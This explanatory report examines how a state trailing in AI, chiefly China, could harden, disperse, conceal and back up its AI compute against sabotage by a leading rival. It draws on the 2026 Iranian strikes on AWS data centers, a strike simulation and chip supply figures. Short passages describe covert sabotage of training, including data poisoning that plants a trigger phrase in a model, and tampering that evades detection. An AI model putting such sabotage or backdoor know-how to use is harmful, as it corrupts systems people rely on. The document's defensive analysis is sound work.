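# Protecting AI computing capacity from sabotage by a leading rival: hardening, dispersal and concealment

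## Why a state that trails in AI might fear an attack on its data centers

AI systems run on compute, meaning specialized chips and the calculation they deliver. An enemy can destroy compute or cut off its electricity, and since 2025 strategists have publicly discussed how governments might sabotage each other's AI programs. Most of them worry about attacks on the leading country. A state that trails in AI also has reason to worry, because the leader might disable its data centers to keep it behind. The trailing state can armor, bury, scatter or hide its sites, but all of this takes time, and a state that is already behind has little to spare. Published analysis is mostly about the United States and China, usually with the US as the defender.

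### What an AI data center does

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, building permits and customs records. It defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), share an owner or operator, and run chips made for AI.

The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of a standard Nvidia rack with 72 chips, which draws over 100 kilowatts, some ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't carry off that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. The chips can't run without a steady supply of electricity and a working cooling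 plant, so an attacker can disable them by striking either one, without hitting the chips themselves.

Developers use this equipment to train models, run them and experiment. In training, the chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster (a group of chips networked to work on one job) for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the output of one Nvidia H100 chip, and that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A finished model also needs compute for every answer it gives a user and every task it carries out as an AI agent. Less visibly, researchers use compute to test ideas in many smaller runs before relying on them in a large one.

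Copies of a finished model can run in many different buildings, and a modest site is enough for most experiments. A large training run is harder to split across sites because its chips normally exchange results at every step. Epoch AI also notes that links between sites can fail and that each site needs its own permits. However, a developer that trains across several sites can use the spare power at each. In late 2025, Epoch AI still expected single-site training to remain the norm for another two years.

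Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that just 86 sites held 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, which gives an attacker a short list of targets. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power (the electricity that the computers alone draw) and the computing capacity of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. The same tracking shows that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

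### Why a leader might attack a follower

A lead in most technologies shrinks as followers copy the leader, but a lead in AI may last if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a loop in which thousands of copies of a model design the next generation of models. Even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year, and they think the first mover's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development while it built a decisive economic and eventually military advantage.

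If that is right, the leader gains a great deal by delaying the follower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that the amount of compute chipmakers sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the leader's stock grows at the same pace and the follower's program stands still for nine months, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's doubles. The setback is larger if the extra compute also speeds up the leader's research.

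The best-known account of sabotage between AI powers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name Hendrycks and two colleagues modeled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that states will sabotage a rival's project before it can build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival could use that AI to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. In their view, sabotage is fairly easy and everyone can see that it is, so no state can expect to complete an open bid for dominance. They present MAIM both as a description of the current situation and as a standoff worth maintaining. Their thesis covers any state's bid for dominance, and Delaney remarks that its logic fits any pair of rival countries.

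In the usual scenario, China trails the United States in AI and sabotages an American project to avoid being dominated. A leading state would have a different motive, because it has little to fear from a program that stays well behind. It might attack if it saw the follower catching up, perhaps with the help of stolen model weights, or if it thought the follower was about to build something the follower could not control. It might also retaliate if the follower sabotaged its sites. Or the two states might already be at war over something else, such as Taiwan.

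Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Delaney gives odds only for Chinese attacks on American AI, with about a 60 percent chance that China would set US development back by six months or more if it otherwise expected to lose nearly all its power. That estimate does not apply to a US attack on China. The US is ahead, a strike would risk war with a nuclear-armed state, and Washington already slows Chinese AI with export controls on chips, which are far less dangerous. An unprovoked missile attack on Chinese data centers in peacetime therefore looks unlikely. Hidden sabotage is more plausible because states routinely hack each other, and Chinese planners cannot rule out a war in which the US would consider missile strikes.

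### The kinds of attack

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder of rising violence:

- Espionage means that intelligence agencies read a developer's internal messages, break into its employees' phones and learn what there is to attack.
- In covert sabotage, hackers or insiders secretly tamper with training data, code, chips or model weights so that a model turns out worse than it should, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment.
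- An open cyberattack deletes code or knocks out a site's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the victim can see that somebody did it.
- A kinetic attack uses missiles, bombs, drones or explosives against data centers or the power plants that feed them, as in the strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026.

The three authors think attackers will probably never need kinetic strikes. Training runs vary somewhat even when nothing is wrong, so engineers may well blame the effects of sabotage on bad luck or an ordinary bug. Delaney lists more drastic attacks, including hired criminals cutting fiber-optic cables or damaging grid connections, the assassination of leading researchers, and, at the extreme, nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent. A defender has to consider the whole range, because a measure that works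 against one kind of attack may do nothing against another, as a concrete roof does nothing to stop an insider.

### How far China is behind

China, the trailing state, has far less AI compute than the United States, so losing the same amount would hurt it more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026. Of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

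An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found 15 percent of total performance in China and about 75 percent in the US. It covered 500 known clusters, while the new estimate tracks chip shipments, so comparing the two doesn't reliably show that China's share fell from 15 to 10 percent.

The most detailed count in absolute terms is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a separate estimate, which worked backward from what Chinese models need for training and use, came out at nearly the same number. The count has four parts:

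| Where the compute comes from | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. According to ChinaTalk, nobody can narrow that range much, because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher middle estimate of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the top of that range is right, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 was smuggled. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as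 lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

The last row of the table matters most to a state that fears attack. More than a third of China's compute is in other countries, much of it in Southeast Asia. China can't bury or hide it, and the United States could try to cut it off without violence, through a new export rule. Excluding the rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total. That share is close to Epoch AI's 10 percent, which is some reason to trust both figures. The 1.8 million is also not much more than Colossus 2 now has at a single site, although China's stock of chips has presumably grown since the count.

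H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which suits training, but leave out memory, which matters more for running models. ChinaTalk points out that the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, scores badly on this scale but is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. So China is probably less far behind in running models than in training them.

A trailing state is at its greatest disadvantage when it has to replace lost chips, and China would find this much harder than the US would. A buyer whose purchases double every nine months acquires about as much compute in any nine months as in all the time before. A state with free access to the world market could therefore replace even a total loss of chips fairly soon, once it had somewhere to put them. China lacks that access. Its main chipmaker, Huawei, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia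 in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and without foreign memory chips the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

One accidental benefit of China's weakness is that its known sites are small. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000. Together the two sites hold about 12 percent of the compute inside China, so destroying both would leave most of the country's chips untouched. This may change, because the pressures that made American sites so large also apply in China. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia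 data centre* describes a reported plan by the Chinese developer DeepSeek for a single one-gigawatt site.

### Three ways to protect a program, and two ways to judge them

The possible defenses are hardening, dispersal and concealment. Hardening means burying a site, armoring it or protecting its power and cooling supplies so that it can withstand attack. Dispersal divides compute among sites far enough apart that one strike cannot hit two. Concealment, which includes the use of decoys, keeps the rival from learning where the compute is or what it is doing. A state can combine all three, but they sometimes conflict. For example, spreading compute across many small sites makes it harder to destroy but gives spies more chances to find something.

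Whether a protective measure is worthwhile depends on two quantities. The first is the surviving share, the fraction of compute that is still usable after an attack. The second is the research speed the state gives up because protected sites cost more, take longer to build or work less efficiently. The state gives up this speed from the start, whether or not an attack ever comes.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between having more compute and protecting it. Suppose protection uses up 20 percent of a state's compute, and 60 percent of the remainder would survive an attack. Without protection, only 10 percent would survive. After an attack, the protected state would have 48 percent of its original compute and the unprotected state 10 percent. Without an attack, they would have 80 and 100 percent. On average, protection leaves a state with more compute if the chance of attack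 exceeds roughly one in three. Real cases are more complicated because research speed does not rise in proportion to compute, and a state that is barely keeping up may care more about avoiding ruin than about the average. The calculation also uses a fixed chance of attack, but strategists disagree over whether fortifying data centers would deter a rival or provoke it.

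## What has to survive and what an attack destroys

The parts of an AI program recover from an attack at very different speeds. Model weights, training code and data are files, so a state that keeps copies elsewhere, offline if it also fears hackers, still has them after a building burns down. Chips, transformers, chillers and buildings take months or years to replace. Factories that make advanced chips are the hardest to replace, because few companies can build the machines inside them and the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China.

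| Asset | How a state gets it back | What decides the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | Restores a copy | Whether a copy exists outside the damaged site |
| An unfinished training run | Resumes from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run | The age of the last save, and whether another large cluster is free |
| Power and cooling equipment | Repairs or reorders it | Spare parts and delivery times, which are long for large transformers |
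| Buildings | Rebuilds, or moves the chips elsewhere | Construction time and the risk of another attack |
| AI chips | Buys or makes new ones | Access to the world market |
| Chip and memory factories | Rebuilds and re-equips them | Access to foreign machines |

Losing chip factories stops work for the longest time, but not immediately, because chips already in service keep running. Losing the chips sets a country that can buy freely back by months, but it could hurt China nearly as much as losing a factory, because many of China's chips are foreign ones that it couldn't legally buy again. Experienced engineers are also hard to replace, and no state can copy them.

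### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

There was little direct evidence of what weapons do to a modern data center until 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Reuters, cited in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a data center run by a major American technology company.

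The attacks began on March 1, a day after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that something struck an AWS building in the UAE and started a fire, and that the fire department shut off the power supply and the backup generators while fighting it. Backup generators protect a site when the grid fails, but not when firefighters have to shut them off. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down near a facility in Bahrain.

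*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers damaged the buildings' structure and power supply, and that in some cases the water used to put out fires did further harm. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* also reports shock waves, flooding from the fire suppression systems and mechanical failures in the cooling. Much of this is functional damage, which stops a site from working without destroying what it houses. In Bahrain, a near miss was enough to cause functional damage.

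AWS had planned for failures by dividing each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, which stand some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of one another, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. This works well against accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once, but an enemy can choose to hit several. The March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, and at the start of April another Iranian attack set fire to a facility there. MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026) identifies the facility as an AWS site, citing a Financial Times report. The loss of a second zone in April took all of AWS's Bahrain region offline.

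AWS's estimates of the repair time kept growing. On the first day it expected to restore connections within several hours, and soon afterwards it said at least a day. By March 3 it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026), and in the spring it told customers to expect several months. On September 15 it gave up on recovering the data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), work was continuing on the other two Emirati zones, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Since that date is for an update, not a reopening, the Bahrain region will probably be out of service for at least nine months.

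Not all of that time went into repairs. The truce between Iran and the United States was shaky, so new equipment might have been hit again, and chips were scarce. Amazon could also do business elsewhere. Kantrowitz (2026) obtained an internal memo from April in which the company advised staff to give both regions lower priority. A government whose only large cluster was down would push much harder to restore it, though it too would be rebuilding within an enemy's reach.

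Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most affected customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. The permanent losses fell on customers who had kept their only copy in the data centers that were hit. This is good evidence that copying files protects them against physical attack, and copying costs very little compared with any other form of protection.

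The strikes are weaker evidence about training clusters, because cloud sites mostly do other work with other equipment. A training cluster's racks use more power, so it depends more heavily on cooling, and damage to one part can halt the whole run. Amazon could also move its customers' work to spare machines in Europe, but a run that occupies 100,000 chips needs another cluster of about that size, and a trailing state is unlikely to have one idle. On the other hand, a developer can copy one checkpoint far more easily than a cloud company can copy the databases of thousands of customers.

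It is also unclear how many of Amazon's servers survived, because AWS's updates describe lost data and lost zones but don't include the number of machines lost. If most chips in a damaged hall still work, a state could move them to another building and lose months, but it would have to find new ones if fire and water ruined them. An American attack would involve heavier and more accurate weapons than Iran's drones, so planners who expect one should assume worse damage per hit than Amazon suffered.

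### A simulation of strikes on compute

A simulation from 2026 estimates how long attacks on compute would delay American and Chinese AI. It works in four steps:

1. The modelers choose a milestone, such as superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and estimate how much effective compute a developer needs to reach it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that trains an equally good model with half the calculation doubles it.
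2. They take a forecast of the world's compute and divide it among countries and sites, using Epoch AI's records of known clusters. China starts with about 14 percent. The modelers lower this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, because they expect Washington to cut off part of China's imported, smuggled and rented chips.
3. They calculate how fast algorithms improve. This too depends on compute, since researchers need chips for experiments and AI systems increasingly do some of the research.
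4. They remove the compute that a strike would destroy and see how much later the country reaches the milestone.

In the minimal scenario, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the chip factories. In the medium scenario, the attacker hits both. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys the factories and 90 percent of existing compute, then destroys 90 percent of new compute every month.

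An attack that hits only data centers causes little delay, even if it destroys 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute, because supply grows so quickly. If the country's stock was doubling every nine months, roughly the pace of the world market, normal deliveries alone would restore its old total in a little over eight months after a 90 percent loss, or about five months after a 50 percent loss. The stock would still be smaller than it would have been without the attack, but the percentage gap would shrink. Twenty-seven months after a 90 percent loss, the stock would be only 11 percent below its original path, or about a month and a half behind schedule.

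Amazon's chief executive says the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), or 100,000 in about 16 days. Yet its Bahrain region is still offline, which suggests that for a well-supplied buyer like Amazon, getting a safe, working site takes longer than replacing the chips. The simulation leaves out the time needed to get a site. A country that loses its buildings and power equipment along with its chips would recover more slowly than chip delivery rates alone imply.

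Attacks on chip factories cause a much longer delay, nearly ten times as long at its peak. The modelers count no more than ten leading factories and packaging plants in the world, and think that destroying them would probably prevent over 90 percent of new compute for years. But such a strike works best early, while most of the compute needed for the milestone is still unbuilt. Stopping production achieves little once a rival has installed enough chips, and the attacker gets clear evidence that the rival's models are dangerous only around that time.

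Combining the two kinds of strike doesn't lengthen the peak delay much, but it keeps factory strikes useful for longer, because a country that has just lost its chips depends more on new ones. Continuing to attack new sites causes the longest delay, since the factories make few chips and the attacker destroys most of those. The modelers estimate that large-scale strikes would delay the country by only about one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

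The defender can shorten the delay by pooling compute, taking it from the rest of the economy and giving it to one project. In the simulation, the state gives 90 percent of its surviving compute, and of all later deliveries, to its leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a minimal strike on the factories, the leading project can have more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

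Pooling a country's surviving compute can offset much of the damage an attack does to the leading developer's research. Say the developer owns 20 percent of the country's compute and uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, the modelers' starting figure. Its research then gets 12.6 percent of the national total. An attack destroys 90 percent of all compute in the country, and the state gives nine-tenths of what is left to the developer's research. Research now gets 9 percent of the original total, a drop of less than a third. If the attack had destroyed only 80 percent, research would have received 18 percent, more than it had before the attack.

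These results depend on some generous assumptions about the defender. It has to keep building at the planned pace, and the government would have to pay for this because private investors and insurers would probably avoid data centers that are being bombed. The results also depend on AI speeding up AI research, which makes lost chips matter less as algorithms improve. If that effect is weak, the delays would be longer. The analysis covers only the loss of compute, not attacks on researchers or the wider power grid.

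The difficulty for an attacker is the number of targets. The modelers expect several dozen, some needing more than one hit, and doubt that even the United States could attack that many targets in a nuclear power without losing control of the escalation. This offers China some reassurance, but its total computing capacity is low, so an attacker could do serious harm by destroying relatively few H100-equivalents if China can't replace them.

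### Where China's replacement chips would come from

The finding that losses soon stop mattering depends on a steady flow of new chips. The simulation assumes that China gets 9 percent of a fast-growing world total, which looks optimistic given current production figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. Nine percent of Nvidia's output alone would be over 2 million. China needs foreign chips to keep such a share, and the United States would do its best to block them if it had just bombed Chinese data centers.

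Huawei's own production is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. It breaks down Huawei's output of 1.5 million chips this year by the memory they use:

- About 750,000 have a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.
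- Some 430,000 use foreign HBM, either from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- The remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

So about a third of this year's chips, the more powerful ones, depend on foreign memory. By Epoch AI's performance figures, the chips with Chinese memory of either kind total roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, and those with Chinese HBM total only 120,000.

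How quickly China could recover depends on which supply lasts. In April, ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of compute inside China. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of it, China would have to replace 1.62 million. The table shows how long this would take if production stayed level and all the output in each row went to replacing losses.

| Source of new chips | H100-equivalents a year | Time to replace the loss |
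|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in 2026, for comparison | 23 million | 26 days |
| Huawei in 2026, with all its sources of memory | 880,000 | 22 months |
| Huawei in 2026, with Chinese memory of either kind | about 500,000 | just over 3 years |
| Huawei in 2026, with Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | over 13 years |
| Huawei in 2028, with Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 19 months |
| Huawei in 2030, with Chinese HBM only, on optimistic assumptions | 12 to 18 million | 5 to 7 weeks |

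Replacing the loss would not take 13 years, because Chinese HBM production is growing quickly, as the row for 2028 shows. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would also contribute. In Epoch AI's figures, they receive a quarter of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026 and 35 percent in 2028. Still, if the loss happened soon, China would probably need one to three years to replace what a buyer with full market access could replace in weeks or months. China's stock will have grown by 2028 or 2030, so a loss then would leave it more to replace than the table assumes.

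New Huawei chips are also a poor substitute for lost Nvidia chips in training. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's hardware but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers are gaining experience with Huawei's software, but for now an attack that destroyed mainly Nvidia chips would hurt training more than the count of H100-equivalents implies. The capacity to run finished models would be easier to recover, because running them depends more on how fast chips can read their memory. By that measure, Huawei's output in 2028 would equal about 2.8 million H100s, nearly three times the figure for arithmetic speed.

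Smuggling could speed recovery from an attack, because replacing losses takes much less memory than catching up with Nvidia. Even the tenfold flow of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI estimates would cost over $40 billion a year, would leave Huawei far behind. By the same figures, smuggled HBM worth a little over $4 billion in 2028 would match China's usable domestic supply and roughly double Huawei's output, cutting the recovery time from 19 months to about 10. Smugglers would have to manage this while the United States was trying hardest to stop them, and a state that expects trouble would do better to stockpile chips and memory beforehand. But chips and memory in storage do no research, and they lose value as newer ones appear.

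China's factories are a more serious weakness. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT makes ten times as much HBM as XMC, the next Chinese supplier it counts. Destroying CXMT's HBM production would therefore eliminate about nine-tenths of China's own supply. Huawei also relies heavily on one contract manufacturer, SMIC, for the processors in its newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to develop its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, until after 2030. Protecting only the data centers would leave China's supply of new chips exposed to attack.

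An attacker may be able to disrupt chipmaking without bombing the factories. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* describes how the war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt production by raising energy costs and creating a shortage of helium, which chip factories need. Any large war involving China could interrupt its supplies in similar ways when it was trying to replace lost chips.

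Because new chips would arrive so slowly, China would have to rely more on pooling the ones that survived, but it may well pool its chips before any attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its compute in clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones. That would help China catch up, but it would use up the reserve of chips that makes pooling valuable after a strike. If the leading developer in the earlier example already owned 60 percent of the country's compute, its research compute would drop from about 38 percent of the national total to 9 percent. That is a loss of three-quarters, compared with less than a third in the earlier example.

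Pooling has practical limits as well. China can't requisition the million or so H100-equivalents that its companies rent abroad. Nvidia and Huawei chips need different software, so engineers can't easily combine them in one job. A government decree would also leave the surviving chips scattered, even if it changed who may use them. To train one large model, engineers would have to move the chips to a single site, which the attacker could hit next, or make distant sites work together.

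## Copying model weights offline and isolating networks

Backups are cheap because even the largest models take up little storage. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint of an unfinished training run is larger because it includes the optimizer state, the running averages used to decide how far to move each weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 14 bytes per parameter, of which two are for the working copy of the weight and twelve are for a more precise copy and two running averages. At that rate, a checkpoint for a trillion parameters takes up 14 TB, seven times the size of the model. *LLMTailor* (2026) also gives a ratio of at least seven.

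One large hard drive can hold 14 TB. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report from IAPS, puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a backup saves

Developers save checkpoints frequently because large clusters often break down. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. After each stop, engineers reload the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. *BitSnap* (2025) reports that developers typically save every few hundred training steps.

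Many of these routine copies are stored too close to the chips to survive an attack. The TierCheck system keeps its most frequent copies in the memory of the same machine and a neighbor in the same rack, and sends full copies to separate storage less often. Losing the rack destroys both nearby copies. Its designers accept this risk because accidents rarely disable a whole rack. A missile, however, could destroy every rack in the hall, along with any storage in the same building.

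A state that expects attacks therefore needs a recent copy at another site. If it delivered a copy there by drive once a week during a 90-day run, an attack would destroy at most a week's work, or 8 percent of the run. A daily copy would cut the loss to about 1 percent, and an ordinary 10-gigabit fiber link can carry 14 TB in a little over three hours. At least some copies should be offline, on drives that nobody leaves plugged into a network, so that hackers can't delete them all at once.

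A finished model is nearly impossible to destroy once copies of its weights exist. Backups don't replace the chips needed to run it, but it doesn't need many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 can hold a 2-terabyte model, and a few more would provide working memory. Almost any surviving site would have that many, though it could serve only a few users with them.

An unfinished run is much more vulnerable. If the run has 30 days to go and the largest surviving cluster is a tenth the size of the old one, finishing would take 300 days. The engineers also need the whole checkpoint, because training can't restart successfully without the optimizer state, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). They also need the training data, the code and the keys to any encrypted files.

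### How many copies to keep

Keeping more copies of the weights makes them harder to destroy but easier to steal. RAND, an American research institute, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief can ignore a well-guarded copy if a less secure one exists elsewhere. IAPS points out that terabyte-sized files are hard to smuggle out through a network. An offline backup lacks this protection because a thief can carry the drive out in a bag.

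The table uses invented odds to show the tradeoff. Each copy has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and a 2 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% |

The first few copies provide most of the benefit, while the risk of theft keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of copies. In practice the risks to each copy aren't independent, because one traitor with a list of the storage sites could expose them all, so five copies under different custodians are safer than ten under one.

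A trailing state can risk keeping more copies of its model weights than the leader can, because the leader already has better models and would gain less by stealing them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) remarks that China has released the weights of most of its models so far. Users around the world hold copies of those models, so no attacker could destroy them all. But developers don't normally publish the optimizer state of an unfinished training run, and they may not release their best models.

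Encrypting a backup keeps a thief from reading a stolen drive, but the owner also loses access if an attack destroys the only key. RAND's strictest security benchmark rules out any system for recovering lost keys, which is a sensible precaution against theft but dangerous for a state that expects to be bombed. Threshold cryptography reduces this danger by dividing a key among several people. If any three of five custodians can unlock a copy, the state can still read it after losing two of them, and two traitors can't open it on their own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes this method among measures against organized criminals and disloyal employees.

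### Tampering that a backup would preserve

Copying a sabotaged model's weights also copies the sabotage, which can be hard to notice. For instance, harmful examples slipped into the training data might make a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase.

Secretly falsifying a rival's calculations has a precedent. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes fast16, malware that altered high-precision calculation software in a computer's memory so that it produced wrong results. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that attackers used it in 2005 and that the United States may have developed it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls an American origin probable and names Iran as the target. According to the Russian report *Один из самых старых вредоносов АНБ США искажал результаты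 ядерных симуляций* (CNews, 2026), the malware was meant to slow a nuclear program and became publicly known only in April 2026.

Fast16 attacked engineering software, where small errors would ruin many simulations. AI training can often absorb such errors. Still, the security company Eclypsium and Nvidia have demonstrated how tampering with the underlying equipment could affect a model's reasoning while ordinary security tools detected nothing. Eclypsium, which describes the demonstration in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), sells protection against this kind of attack and so has a reason to stress the danger.

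Chips also make undetected errors without sabotage. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such errors could affect its training every one to two weeks. Some cause a sudden jump in the model's error rate that fades as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm. Engineers who watch only for sudden jumps could therefore miss the worst faults. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recalculating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious limited the damage. However, their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and they simulated accidental faults, whereas a saboteur would try to cause errors too small to look suspicious.

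Older copies are the main protection against tampering that goes unnoticed for weeks. Suppose engineers save a copy every seven days, an attacker alters the weights on day 20, and the engineers discover the change on day 60. If they kept every copy, they can return to day 14 and lose 46 days of work. If they kept only the latest three, from days 42, 49 and 56, all three are damaged and the engineers must start again. Thirteen weekly copies of a trillion-parameter run take only 182 TB, so there is little reason to delete any before the run ends. But if the attacker poisoned the data before training began, every copy is affected.

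Going back also requires knowing which copy is clean, and several checks help with this:

- **Signed records.** Engineers compute a short digital fingerprint of each file, sign it and store it on media that nobody can overwrite. If the file later changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. A signature can't reveal that someone had already altered the file before the signing.
- **Reproducible builds.** Two teams separately turn the same source code into a working program and compare the results. A difference points to tampering on one of the machines, but both teams will faithfully reproduce any malicious line in the source code.
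- **Repeated computation.** Engineers rerun part of the training on other machines and compare the weights. This can catch faulty or altered chips but not poisoned data, which has the same effect both times.

Repeating a whole training run would double the computation, but rerunning a sample of its steps is often enough. If tampering affects one step in a hundred, rerunning 1,000 randomly chosen steps will almost certainly catch it. In a run of 100,000 steps, that adds about 1 percent to the computation. A single altered step would probably escape, since the sample has only a 1 percent chance of including it. The machines that rerun the steps must be on a separate network with separately installed software. Fast16 spread by itself between computers, so engineers who checked a result on a neighboring machine might have got the same wrong answer. The software must also give identical results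 each time, which engineers have to arrange because training on many chips normally produces small rounding differences.

### What an air gap stops

An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection to the outside world, so a hacker abroad can't log in to delete files, send out stolen weights or shut down the cooling. This stops the cheapest and most deniable kinds of attack, but it doesn't protect against missiles.

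Isolating a network also leaves other ways in. Employees can carry malware inside, knowingly or not, and most accounts hold that Stuxnet reached Iran's enrichment plant on a USB drive. Training data also has to come from outside. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that all incoming data be held in a separate area for screening, but they concede that today's screening methods can't reliably catch content planted by a skilled attacker.

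IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before installation, and it urges Western countries to stop buying key data center components from China. China faces the same risk from Western equipment, and probably a greater one, because its smuggled chips pass through middlemen whom a foreign intelligence agency could recruit or impersonate.

China also can't fully rely on firmware signing, a standard protection. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires AI chips to reject any firmware, the basic software built into a device, that lacks the manufacturer's signature. For most foreign chips in China, the manufacturer is Nvidia, an American company, so a Chinese operator would have to trust that Washington could not obtain a valid signature. Huawei's chips avoid this problem, but they are scarcer and harder to train on.

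### Security Level 5

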